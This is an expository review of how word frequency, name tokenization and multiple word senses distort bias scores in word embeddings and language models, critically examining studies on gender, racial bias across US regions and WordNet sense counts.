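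*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) provides a better test of a related claim. It compared 30 words for people in general, such as "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. In a FastText embedding trained on over 630 billion words, the words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women (d = 0.465). Bailey and colleagues used embeddings rather than counts of "he" and "she" because English writers have long used "he" for a person of unknown gender, so a surplus of "he" could reflect that convention.

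In supplementary analyses, they compared the frequency ranks of the two gendered lists and found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.416). A test on 74 words can miss a moderate gap, so this doesn't prove that the lists are balanced. But the result also held when they removed some of the most unequal pairs, "he", "him", "man" and their female counterparts (d = 0.43). Unequal seeds are therefore a less convincing explanation here than for the 77%.

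The most recent work in this line tests the frequency of the target words rather than the seeds. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, scored about 100,000 English words and phrases with 12 models and found that abstract terms lean more male than concrete ones. For single words, the average correlation between male score and rated concreteness was −0.085. After they controlled for the target word's frequency, the standardized coefficient was −0.091, and it stayed negative when they added the number of senses and six other properties. The association was stronger for phrases, but controlling for the frequency, length and part of speech of their words removed roughly half of it. Target frequency thus accounts for little of the pattern in single words. The controls don't cover the frequencies of the seeds, but these could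 create the pattern only if they interacted with concreteness in some way.

### How large is the effect in ordinary text?

Frequent words score as male even after shuffling makes their contexts random, so word frequencies and the training method are enough to produce this result. A male lean among frequent words is therefore not, by itself, evidence about how people write.

The lean in real text may not be entirely an artefact, though Valentini, Rosati and colleagues come close to saying it is when they conclude that the dependence on frequency "does not originate from actual properties of the texts". Frequent words could also appear more often with masculine words in real sentences, which would add to the effect of frequency itself. The PMI score is evidence against a strong trend of this kind in direct co-occurrence, but it doesn't measure the indirect associations that motivated the shuffling.

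Comparing effect sizes before and after shuffling doesn't show how large the artefact is, because each effect size is a mean divided by a standard deviation, and shuffling changes both. In real text, scores within a bin vary partly because the words mean different things, and shuffling removes that variation. Averaging over five shuffled corpora then reduces the random variation too. Suppose the words in a bin have a mean score of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, all of it independent noise. The effect size is −0.5. Averaging five such scores per word cuts the standard deviation to 0.018, so the effect size becomes −1.1 even though the mean score is still −0.02.

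The experiment with "he" comes closer to an answer because it uses real sentences, but its largest reversals come from extreme conditions. At 10^4 occurrences, "he" is about 330 times rarer than "she", although it is normally the more common of the two. The first reduced corpus is more informative because "she" is 3.4 times as common as "he", almost an exact reversal of the normal imbalance. A word whose score changes little between the full corpus and this one is little affected by the imbalance in ordinary text. Measuring how much of the 77% is an artefact would require repeating the count on an embedding of the same web text with seed words of equal frequency, which neither Buenos Aires study attempted.

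## Can name frequency explain a measured racial bias?

People mostly write about the people around them, so the frequency of a first name differs from place to place. If frequency moves a name's vector, a racial bias score can differ between two cities even if their residents write about Black and white people in the same way. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, tested for this in tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They found that WEAT scores predicted several measures of local racial animus, and concluded that the frequency of Black names explained all of these relationships. The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others, and it doesn't show how name frequency affects the score.

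### WEAT scores for 214 metropolitan areas

The team began with a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014. They assigned each tweet to a metropolitan area by its coordinates or the location in the user's profile, and removed retweets. After they dropped areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets, 1.12 billion tweets remained.

Half a million tweets is little text for training an embedding from scratch, so Van Loon and colleagues first trained a shared word2vec model (the CBOW variant) on about a million tweets, with the same number from each area. For each area, they then continued training this model on 500,000 local tweets to adjust the vectors to local usage. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

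The names and the pleasant and unpleasant words came from the original WEAT lists. A higher score means that Black names lie closer to unpleasant words, relative to pleasant ones, than white names do. The score is the raw difference, not the effect size d, so it depends on the size of the underlying associations.

They compared the scores with five regional measures:

- Implicit bias is the average result of everyone in the area who took the race version of the Implicit Association Test on a public website.
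- Explicit bias is how much warmer the same people said they felt towards European Americans than towards African Americans.
- Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from a national election survey, and the averages include only white respondents.
- Residential segregation is the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread.

The table gives the standardized coefficient of the WEAT score from a separate regression for each combination of measure and controls. The figures are the same in the preprint and the published version.

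| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Percent Black | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative Black name frequency | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The standard controls are poverty, population, density, education, rural share and region of the country. Relative Black name frequency is the proportion of Black names among all occurrences of the WEAT names in an area's tweets. The regressions in the last two rows each control for only one variable.

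A researcher using the usual social and economic controls would have reported five significant relationships, but none is significant when name frequency is the only control.

### Are positive words more frequent?

Van Loon and colleagues propose that name frequency can explain the measured bias because embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other and writers use positive words more often than negative ones. A rare name would then lie closer to negative words regardless of what people wrote about those with that name.

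In an invented example, two frequent words have an average cosine of 0.30 and any other pair has 0.20, regardless of meaning. Pleasant words and white names are frequent, while unpleasant words and Black names are rare. White names then have an average cosine of 0.30 with pleasant words and 0.20 with unpleasant words, a difference of 0.10. Black names average 0.20 with both, so the WEAT difference between the two groups of names is 0.10. In text from a city where Black names are also frequent, they have the same cosines as white names and the WEAT difference is zero.

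For the second part, van Loon and colleagues cite two conflicting works. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) paid native speakers of ten languages to rate about 100,000 common words from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). The median rating was above the neutral 5 in all 24 of their corpora, which shows only that common vocabulary contains more positive words than negative ones. They also checked whether more frequent words were more positive, and concluded that positivity is "strongly independent" of frequency. In English tweets, the correlation between a word's rating and its frequency rank was −0.097. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so rarer words were slightly less positive, by about 0.4 points across the 5,000 most common words.

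Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) provide better support in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*. They looked up how often 1,034 English words appear in a trillion words of web text. Psychologists had chosen the words to cover the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. Pleasant words tended to be more common. Pleasantness had a correlation of 0.222 with frequency and 0.368 with the logarithm of frequency, and German and Spanish gave similar results. There were many exceptions. For example, "dead" and "distressed" had the same negative rating, but "dead" was 30 times as common.

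The two teams later argued about which analysis was right. In Dodds, Clark and colleagues' *Reply to Garcia et al.* (2015), the ratings of words in Google Books correlate at +0.105 with log frequency and −0.042 with rank. Dodds and colleagues defend rank. They also object that the log-frequency analysis used a merged word list that covers rarer words unevenly, since it includes Twitter words such as "lolz". Their objection to the word list is good, but log frequency is more relevant to embeddings than rank, because vectors change with each tenfold difference in frequency, and most of these differences lie within the first few hundred ranks.

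Positive words therefore seem to be somewhat more frequent, but a weak tendency across thousands of words is little evidence about the short lists in a WEAT. The explanation requires that the pleasant words on these lists be more common in tweets than the unpleasant ones. The words are easy to count, but the published paper gives no counts.

### How much does name frequency explain?

Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign for a measure of prejudice. Areas whose tweets had higher anti-Black scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. Van Loon and colleagues point this out but don't explain it.

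The choice of respondents may be part of the reason. The implicit and explicit measures average everyone who took the test, including Black respondents. Suppose white respondents average 0.40 on a test everywhere and Black respondents average 0. An area where 5% of respondents are Black averages 0.38, and one where 40% are Black averages 0.24, even though each group's attitudes are the same in both areas. If WEAT scores are high where few Black people live, they will correlate positively with such an average. The two survey measures include only white respondents, so this effect can't occur in them. Their negative signs would make sense if white people in areas with few Black residents expressed less resentment.

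The mixed signs are thus much easier to explain if the bias score indirectly measures how many Black people live in an area than if it measures hostile language. They support the team's general conclusion at least as well as the loss of significance does.

The results for segregation are weaker. The coefficient is −0.12 with the standard controls, with percent Black and with name frequency, but it is significant only in the first case, so the estimates differ in precision, not size. A coefficient of −0.12 that misses the 5% threshold must have a standard error of about 0.06 or more, so its 95% confidence interval extends at least from −0.24 to 0, which includes the original −0.19. The segregation data are therefore compatible with name frequency explaining all of the association or none of it. The evidence is much better for implicit bias, where the coefficient itself falls by about three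 quarters.

The paper's title also says that the WEAT predicts bias "only via name frequency", which depends on the difference between the last two rows. For implicit bias, the coefficient is 0.12 after controlling for percent Black and 0.06 after controlling for name frequency. That gap is small for a sample of 214 areas, and the team doesn't report a test of it. The two controls also overlap heavily. Van Loon and colleagues state in the preprint that the Black share of the population explains over half of the variance in the share of Black names. Controlling for name frequency might lower the coefficient further just because name frequency reflects who uses Twitter in an area more closely than the census does.

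Even if name frequency accounts for all five correlations, there are at least three ways in which it could be related to the WEAT score:

1. Rare names may lie closer to unpleasant words because both are rare, as van Loon and colleagues propose.
2. The contexts may really differ. Where many Black people live, more of the tweets that contain Black names probably come from friends and relatives of the people named. Elsewhere, a larger share may concern celebrities or crime reports. Controlling for name frequency would then remove a real difference in how people write.
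3. The training procedure may matter. In CBOW, a name's vector changes only when the name occurs near a word that the program is predicting. If a name hardly occurs in an area's tweets, its vector stays close to the one from the shared model, and the local score partly reflects national usage.

The relationship would be an artefact under the first and third explanations, but not the second. The regressions can't distinguish between them. Shuffling the words in each area's tweets before the second round of training would help, because any remaining relationship with racial attitudes could not come from what people wrote about the names. Until someone does this, the paper's description of the measured bias as a "complete methodological artifact" is too strong.

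### Is rarity a nuisance or a sign of social distance?

Van Loon and colleagues treat the rarity of Black names as a source of error, but one could object that rarity is itself a social fact. If white residents of a city have few Black friends, colleagues or neighbours, Black names will be rare in their tweets, and controlling for name frequency removes information about that lack of contact.

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) describe a group's frequency in text as one of the variables that make up race and gender in American culture. In their account, a model that represents rare names poorly puts people with those names at a disadvantage, whatever the cause of the poor representation.

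The right view depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether people in one city write more negatively about Black people than people in another has to remove the effect of name rarity. A researcher interested in social distance could use rarity, but would do better to count the names, because WEAT combines rarity and portrayal in a single score for unpleasantness. A count also takes less computation than an embedding, is easier to interpret, and can be adjusted for the size of the local Black population.

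The regional data also give a reason not to treat the rarity of Black names as a sign of hostility. If WEAT scores are high where Black names are rare, as van Loon and colleagues report, their coefficients imply that white respondents in those areas expressed less racial resentment.

### Name frequency in language models

Wolfe and Caliskan tested the link between rarity and unpleasantness across individual names instead of regions. They labelled 3,757 US first names by the race and gender of most people who have them, and counted the names in copies or approximations of the text used to train the language models BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. In Wikipedia, the median number of occurrences was 28,455 for white male names, 21,857 for Black male names, 5,968 for white female names and 1,566 for Black female names. Rarity in this corpus therefore depends at least as much on gender as on race, and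 minority names are not always rarer than white names.

They then computed a bias score for each name from its vector in the sentence "This person's name is …" and correlated the scores with frequency. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare how the names rank on the two variables.

| Association and names tested | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, 25-word lists, non-white names | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
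| Pleasantness, 8-word lists, non-white names | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Career over family, female names | −0.553 | 0.065 | 0.063 | −0.333 |

The abstract gives the 0.492 figure, and van Loon and colleagues cite the paper for a high correlation between frequency and bias. But the correlation disappears in BERT with the shorter word lists, and it is close to zero or negative in most of the other cells. For gender, the relationship is reversed in BERT, where more common female names were more strongly associated with family and so had more stereotyped scores. The table is therefore inconsistent with a general rule that rarity increases bias.

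Frequency also affects how a language model divides a name into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed list. A common name is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into fragments. BERT had single tokens for 61.9% of the white male names, 56.3% of the Black male names and 8.1% of the Black female names. Across all names, the correlation between frequency and having a single token was 0.835.

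Wolfe and Caliskan also argued that the models overfit rare names, meaning that they rely too heavily on the few contexts in which those names occurred during training. Their evidence was that the vectors of rare names varied less from sentence to sentence, and that they seemed to have moved further from the vectors the model starts with. Wolfe's *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022) withdraws the second result because of a bug in the code. By the original paper's reasoning, the second measure was needed to tell overfitting from underfitting, so the overfitting claim no longer has adequate support.

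Because race, frequency and number of tokens are related, later studies have tried to vary one while holding others constant. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) grouped 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens. An and Rudinger inserted the names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded, for each name, which words in the wrong answers led a BERT model to choose those answers. "Violent", for example, might mislead the model more often for "Nichelle" than for "Nancy". They then tested whether these error patterns could predict a name's group. Among single-token names, the patterns separated Black female names from white female names perfectly. They also distinguished names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. The study didn't hold frequency constant, so frequency could still account for part of either result.

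Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, included both name popularity and race in one regression. They asked five small language models which of two names better fitted sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and collected 300,000 answers. All five models favoured the more popular name. The coefficient for white names was positive in three models and negative in two. The popularity coefficient was larger than the race coefficient in only three models, although Bhetwal and colleagues rank popularity above race as a source of bias, and they don't state how they scaled popularity. They also used only the 500 most popular names for each gender and decade, so they left out the rare names, where frequency should matter most.

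Nayeem and Rafiei's *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) has the largest set of names, with nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register. It also covers the token lists of 12 language models. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of white names and 17.6% of Black names had a single token in at least one model. Controlling for gender, length and the number of voters with the name reduced but did not close the gap. If a white name had a 50% chance of having a single token, a comparable Black name had about a 30% chance.

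To test whether this matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names matched for race and gender and similar in frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token and the other had two or three. They put the names into short evaluations and measured how strongly three models favoured certain adjectives at an intermediate stage of processing. Averaged over the models, single-token names scored higher for promise, competence and trustworthiness. They also scored higher for health concern, which depends on words such as "worried" and "ill", so their advantage was not the general association with pleasant words that van Loon and colleagues' explanation would suggest for frequent names. By the models' final stage, the differences for competence and health concern had reversed, so the effect on what a model writes is unclear.

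Both 2026 studies measure frequency by the number of people who have a name, because counts from the training text were unavailable. If newspapers and websites mention Black people less often than white people, relative to their numbers, a Black name will be rarer in the text than a white name with the same number of bearers. Frequency may then still explain some of the racial gap that remains after these controls.

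## How do multiple word senses affect a bias score, and can WordNet count them?

When a word has several senses, a static embedding blends them into one vector, so the word's bias score is a blend too. "Black" is a racial label, but it also names a colour and, in "black humour", means grim. A researcher who scores "black" against pleasant and unpleasant words therefore measures how people write about dresses, coffee and jokes as well as how they write about Black people.

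### A vector as a mixture of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, begin with a thought experiment. Suppose someone went through a corpus and labelled every "tie" as the garment, the drawn match or the act of fastening, and then trained a separate vector for each label. Arora and colleagues argue that the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the three:

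v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃).

Their proof adapts the model of drifting topics from *RAND-WALK* and has two steps:

1. From the model they derive that a word's vector is roughly a linear transformation of the average vector of its neighbours, taken over every window of text in which the word occurs. The transformation is the same for all words.
2. The windows around an ambiguous word fall into groups, one per sense, so the overall average is the average of the groups weighted by their sizes. A linear transformation preserves weighted averages. If a word's two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, then

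v(w) ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v(s₁) + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v(s₂).

To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both members of each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia. With ten pairs, the GloVe vector of a merged word had an average cosine of 0.91 with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. For real words, they built rough sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. A word's skip-gram vector had an average cosine of 0.73 with the nearest combination of its sense vectors. This second test allowed any weights, so it supports the idea that a word's vector is a mixture of its sense vectors but doesn't show that each sense's weight equals its share of the word's uses.

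Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) provide evidence about the weights in *Probing for Semantic Classes*. They used Wikipedia links to identify what a noun refers to in each sentence, such as whether "apple" is a food or an organization. They sorted these meanings into 34 broad classes and trained a vector for each combination of word and class. For every word, they then made two artificial vectors, a plain sum of its sense vectors and a sum weighted by frequency. They trained classifiers to recover all of a word's classes from its vector and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

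The classifiers did best with the plain sum (0.832 with 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors) and worst with the frequency-weighted sum (0.752). With ordinary word vectors, they scored 0.787. Rare senses therefore seem to have more weight in a real embedding than their share of a word's uses, but less than they would if all senses counted equally. But the classifiers' ability to recover a sense from ordinary vectors dropped sharply when it made up less than 30% of a word's occurrences.

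A likely reason that a minority sense keeps more than its share is that SGNS approximates PMI, which is logarithmic. Suppose 30% of the uses of "black" are racial, and a neighbouring word occurs only with that sense, 20 times as often as chance predicts. Its PMI with the racial sense is log 20 = 3.0. With "black" as a whole, it occurs 0.3 × 20 = 6 times as often as chance predicts, so the PMI is log 6 = 1.8. The association keeps 60% of its strength, although the sense has only 30% of the uses. Arora and colleagues' formula is therefore a fair first approximation, but it probably understates the weight of minority senses.

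### What the mixture does to a score

The consequence is easiest to see with a score that is linear in the target word's vector, such as RIPA. The score of a weighted sum is then the weighted sum of the scores. In an invented example, a positive score means a lean towards pleasant words. The colour sense of "black" makes up 70% of its uses and scores 0.05, while the racial sense makes up 30% and scores −0.20. The word's score is

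0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × (−0.20) = 0.035 − 0.060 = −0.025.

The word looks almost neutral even though its racial sense leans clearly towards unpleasant words. In a second corpus where 70% of the uses are racial and each sense scores the same as before, the word scores −0.125. A researcher comparing the two corpora would report a fivefold difference in bias, although the only difference is that writers in the second corpus used the word more often for people and less often for things.

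Suppose the identity sense makes up a share p of a word's uses and has a score s, and the other senses have an average score t. The word's score then differs from s by (1 − p) × (t − s). The table applies this formula to three invented words, each with two senses and an identity sense that scores −0.20.

| Share of identity sense | Score of other sense | Word's score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.05 | −0.025 | +0.175 |
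| 95% | +0.05 | −0.188 | +0.012 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.340 | −0.140 |

The first word looks much less negative than its identity sense, the second looks about the same as its identity sense, and the third looks more negative. All three words have the same number of senses, so the count can't predict the size or direction of the shift in a word's score. Predicting the shift requires knowing which senses the word has and how common each one is.

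A count of senses may still help predict how accurate a score is. If a word has more senses, its identity sense is likely to make up a smaller share of its uses, and its score may be further from the one the researcher wants. Joseph and Morgan tested the number of senses as a moderator.

Cosine scores differ slightly because the cosine divides by the length of the mixed vector. Two sense vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, mixed 70 to 30, give a vector of length √(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.76. Dividing by this length turns −0.025 into −0.033. If both senses scored −0.20, the mixture would score −0.26. A mixture of very different senses is shorter than the vectors it combines, so its cosine score can lie outside the range of the senses' scores.

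Ambiguity could also shift many words in the same direction. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell words with one class from words with several, using vectors scaled to length 1. It was right 77.9% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both, so the two groups differ along some direction in the embedding. If the seed words on the two sides of a bias score also differed along that direction, ambiguous words would tend to lean to one side whatever their meanings. But Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have recognized particular classes that ambiguous words often belong to. They also didn't compute any bias scores.

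### Scoring the senses separately

Scoring each sense separately can show differences that a single vector per word hides. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, did this with LMMS and ARES, two sets of ready-made vectors that have a separate vector for each WordNet sense. They also wrote a test set for words with both a social and a less social meaning. It covers "black" as a race and as a colour, 16 words such as "Japanese" as a nationality and as a language, and engineer, carpenter, guide, mentor, judge and nurse as nouns and as verbs. The test sentences come from templates and include "Black people are friendly" and "The black dress is ugly".

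For LMMS and ARES, which ignore the sentence, Zhou and colleagues used only the target and attribute words, with a sense assigned to each by hand. For comparison, they also averaged all of each word's sense vectors, with equal weights, into a single vector. Scores further from zero mean more bias. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the scale, so the useful comparisons are between senses in the same embedding.

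| Words and sense | LMMS, word average | LMMS, this sense | ARES, word average | ARES, this sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black", race | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| "Black", colour | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| "Japanese" etc., nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| "Japanese" etc., language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
| Occupations, noun | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Occupations, verb | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

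The racial sense of "black" scored higher than the colour sense in both embeddings, by a wide margin in LMMS and a narrow one in ARES. Occupations had more gender bias as nouns than as verbs. In a separate analysis of LMMS, the noun sense of "nurse" leaned strongly female, the noun senses of all the other occupations leaned male, and the verb senses were generally less gendered. Verb uses can therefore dilute an occupation's gender score, as the mixture account predicts.

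The result for nationalities is less expected, because the language sense scored higher. Zhou and colleagues point out that writers often use the two senses almost interchangeably. The adjectives may matter too. In the paper's examples, people are "nice" or "stupid" while a language is "easy" or "difficult to understand", so the two scores may not measure the same kind of unpleasantness.

In five of the six pairings of an embedding with two senses of a word, the word average lies between the scores of the two senses. The exception is "black" in LMMS, where the average (5.36) is higher than either. This could be because mixing vectors shortens them, or because the average includes every WordNet sense of "black", several of which, such as "sinister" and "disgraceful", are highly unpleasant. Either way, an equally weighted average gives rare senses more weight than an ordinary embedding does,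 so these word scores don't show what word2vec or GloVe would give.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that sense-level bias exists "even in cases where no biases are found at word-level". Part of their evidence is that WEAT effect sizes were further from zero for senses than for words in all five categories they could test. They had to drop three others because LMMS and ARES have no vectors for personal names. For senses, they compared every sense of one word with every sense of the other and kept the highest cosine, but for words they used averages. The two procedures would give different results even if averaging hid no bias.

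Their Word Association Test, which correlates words' gender scores with scores derived from people's word associations, gave the opposite result. In LMMS the correlation was 0.53 for word vectors and 0.41 for sense vectors, and in ARES it was 0.46 and 0.31. Zhou and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as less bias. They are better described as lower agreement with human associations, which is separate from how large the gender scores are.

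### Do separate senses improve agreement with people?

If blending a word's senses into one vector makes the vector inaccurate, giving each sense its own vector should bring similarity scores closer to human judgement. Several teams reported such gains, and Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018) later tested in *Coming to Your Senses* whether separating the senses caused them. In the usual test, people rate how similar two words are, such as "table" and "chair", and researchers correlate the ratings with the cosines between the words' vectors. When words have several sense vectors, researchers often average the cosines over all pairs of senses.

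Dubossarsky and colleagues first tested two corpora in which the true senses were known. One was OntoNotes, a corpus of 1.5 million words in which human annotators had marked many of the senses. The other was a version of Wikipedia with artificial ambiguous words, made by merging pairs of words as Arora and colleagues had done. They trained skip-gram twice on each corpus, once with one vector per word and once with one per sense. Using the correct sense vectors reduced agreement with human ratings. On WordSim-353, a standard set of rated word pairs, the correlation (multiplied by 100) fell from 44.7 to 41.3 in OntoNotes and from 68.7 to 66.4 in Wikipedia with randomly merged words.

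They then ran the reverse test, with meaningless senses. In two earlier models, one by Li and Jurafsky and one by Mancini and colleagues, they shuffled the sense labels among each word's occurrences, so "chair₁" and "chair₂" each contained a random mix of the furniture and person uses. The table shows the correlation first with one vector per word, then with sense vectors. SCWS is a second set of rated word pairs.

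| Model and test | Original senses | Random senses |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Jurafsky, WordSim-353 | 61.0 → 67.8 | 60.5 → 68.2 |
| Li and Jurafsky, SCWS | 58.9 → 66.2 | 57.4 → 66.2 |
| Mancini and colleagues, WordSim-353 | 49.1 → 55.6 | 58.3 → 64.5 |
| Mancini and colleagues, SCWS | 57.2 → 62.1 | 62.4 → 65.2 |

Random senses improved agreement in every row, and in three of the four they helped about as much as the original senses or more. In the last row, the gain was 2.8 points with random senses and 4.9 with the original ones, so calling the results "almost identical" is slightly too strong. With an ordinary skip-gram model, random senses also helped on SCWS (65.7 to 67.3) but not on WordSim-353 (70 to 69.8).

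Dubossarsky and colleagues attribute the gains to sampling. Splitting a word's occurrences into groups produces several estimates of its vector, and averaging the cosines between many such estimates can measure similarity better than a single cosine. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument for this is only a partial explanation. Their control is still convincing, and it applies to bias scores. If a score changes when a researcher splits a word into senses, the same split with random labels would show how much of the change comes from having more vectors. Zhou and colleagues' comparison has no such control. The omission matters most for their WEAT results, because the highest of many cosines tends to rise with the number of vectors compared, whether or not those vectors represent real senses.

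Dubossarsky and colleagues' results rule out using the earlier gains as proof that blended senses damage an embedding, but ambiguity may still be harmful. They conclude that similarity ratings, which mostly concern the sense that comes to mind when people see two words together, are a poor test of sense vectors in general.

### What does a synset count include?

Few corpora have sense labels, so researchers usually rely on WordNet's sense counts. Each WordNet entry is a synset, a single meaning shared by all the words that can express it. For example, "nanny", "nursemaid" and "nurse" share a synset defined as a woman who looks after children. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond report that Princeton University released WordNet 3.0 in 2006 and has since issued only a maintenance version, 3.1, in 2011.

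Open English Wordnet, a volunteer project, has continued the work, releasing an edition almost every year since 2019. The table gives counts from its website, where the file for "thug" is labeled as the 2024 edition.

| Word form | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 4 | 1 | 14 | 19 |
| Black | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| nurse | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| thug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Even with these few entries, a researcher has to make several choices. The most basic is whether to count senses for all parts of speech or only for nouns. "Nurse" has seven senses in total, two of them as a noun. An embedding normally has one vector for both the noun and the verb, so the total of seven corresponds better to what the vector contains.

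Capitalization makes a larger difference for "black". In Open English Wordnet, the four noun senses of the lower-case form are the colour, darkness, the dark pieces in a board game and mourning clothes, so a count of only those nouns would include no racial sense. The noun for a person is under the capitalized form, together with the actress Shirley Temple Black and the chemist Joseph Black. Many embeddings are trained on lower-cased text, which merges the two forms and brings the total to 22 senses across all parts of speech.

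WordNet also makes very fine distinctions. Its entry for "nurse" lists treating an illness, working as a nurse and handling something carefully as three separate verb senses, though all three probably occur near many of the same words as the noun. Breastfeeding a baby and nursing a grudge are less related to the job, and the breastfeeding sense could make the word's gender score more female. A count of senses weights all five equally.

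People have trouble applying such distinctions consistently. In *Homonymy Information for English WordNet*, Hall Maudslay and Teufel (2022) had two annotators match WordNet senses to senses in the Oxford English Dictionary. The annotators chose the same sense 80.4% of the time, but chose senses under the same dictionary headword 97.6% of the time.

Those headwords separate senses that share an origin from senses that share only a spelling. The "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river are homonyms, or historically unrelated words. The "newspaper" that someone spills coffee on and the "newspaper" that fires its editor are related senses of one word, which linguists call polysemy. WordNet lists both kinds in the same way. Hall Maudslay and Teufel used a language model to match WordNet's definitions to the Oxford dictionary and released the resulting labels. Their best version reached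 an F1 of 0.97 on senses that people had matched by hand.

Such labels would let a researcher count homonyms separately, but they don't measure how far apart two senses lie in an embedding. The senses of "body" in "a person's body" and "a guitar's body" are related by metaphor, yet they occur in very different contexts. However, Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson (2021) compared 964 words with one sense, 4,096 with related senses and 355 with unrelated senses, and found detectable differences between the groups in some types of vector but not others.

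A synset count also ignores how dominant each sense is, so a word with one common and one rare sense gets the same count as a word whose two senses are equally common. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues give the example of "Friday", which is a day of the week and also, in Wikipedia, the name of a mountain. When they gave both meanings equal weight, a classifier labelled "Friday" as a place in a sentence about an announcement by a US attorney's office. When they weighted the meanings by frequency, it correctly labelled the word as a time.

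A word vector can hold only a limited number of distinguishable parts. Arora and colleagues tried to break word vectors down into about 2,000 recurring topics and got the best results with at most five topics per word. Allowing more than five mostly added noise, so many of the 19 senses of "black" probably leave no recognizable trace in its vector.

### Missing senses and changing editions

Princeton's WordNet has changed little since 2006, so it lacks many later words and meanings. Version 3.0, as reprinted on the dictionary site Wordnik, gives one sense for "thug", a violent young criminal. Open English Wordnet (2024) adds a verb for acting like a criminal "but with positive connotations". Switching from the old version to the new one therefore doubles the word's sense count, even if the corpus stays the same. For a bias score, whether the new sense is favourable matters more than the higher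 count, because favourable uses could move the word's vector closer to pleasant words than the criminal sense alone would.

"Boy" has the reverse problem. WordNet 3.0, again as Wordnik reprints it, lists four noun senses, one of which is a slur for a Black man. HyperDic's *boy* page, which uses WordNet's definitions but doesn't give a version, lists only three and omits the slur, the sense most relevant to a study of racial bias. HyperDic's *negro* page gives two senses, as the 2024 edition does for "thug", but they are a noun and an adjective for the same racial group, so the second adds no unrelated meaning.

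The newest edition of Open English Wordnet, published on 31 December 2025, changes the counts again by moving proper nouns to a separate resource, Open English Namenet. The project reports 107,519 synsets in the core edition, down from 120,630 in the 2024 edition. A second version, 2025+, adds a checked selection of names and has 120,564 synsets. "Black" should lose its senses for the actress and the chemist in the core edition but keep them in 2025+. Recent editions have also added gendered terms and changed how the database represents feminine forms, and both changes directly affect identity words. A synset count is therefore hard to reproduce unless the researcher reports the edition, the parts of speech and the treatment of capital letters.

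### Do frequent words have more meanings?

Sense counts also matter because they are related to frequency. In the 1940s the linguist George Kingsley Zipf proposed that a word's number of meanings grows roughly with the square root of its frequency:

m ∝ √f.

Under Zipf's meaning-frequency law, a word that is 100 times as common as another should have about ten times as many meanings. Plotting number of meanings against frequency on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with a slope of one half. The law describes averages over large groups of words, in which the peculiarities of individual words cancel out.

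Individual words can depart widely from Zipf's formula. "Boy" is normally much more common than "nurse", but it has four senses in WordNet 3.0, while "nurse" has seven in Open English Wordnet. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues provide a broader test. As a baseline for their classifier, they used frequency alone to predict whether a word had one class of meaning or several. The prediction was right for 64.8% of the words, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't a direct test of Zipf's formula, because their data consist of nouns and names in Wikipedia and their 34 classes are much broader than synsets. It does suggest that frequency is a poor substitute for information about a particular word's senses.

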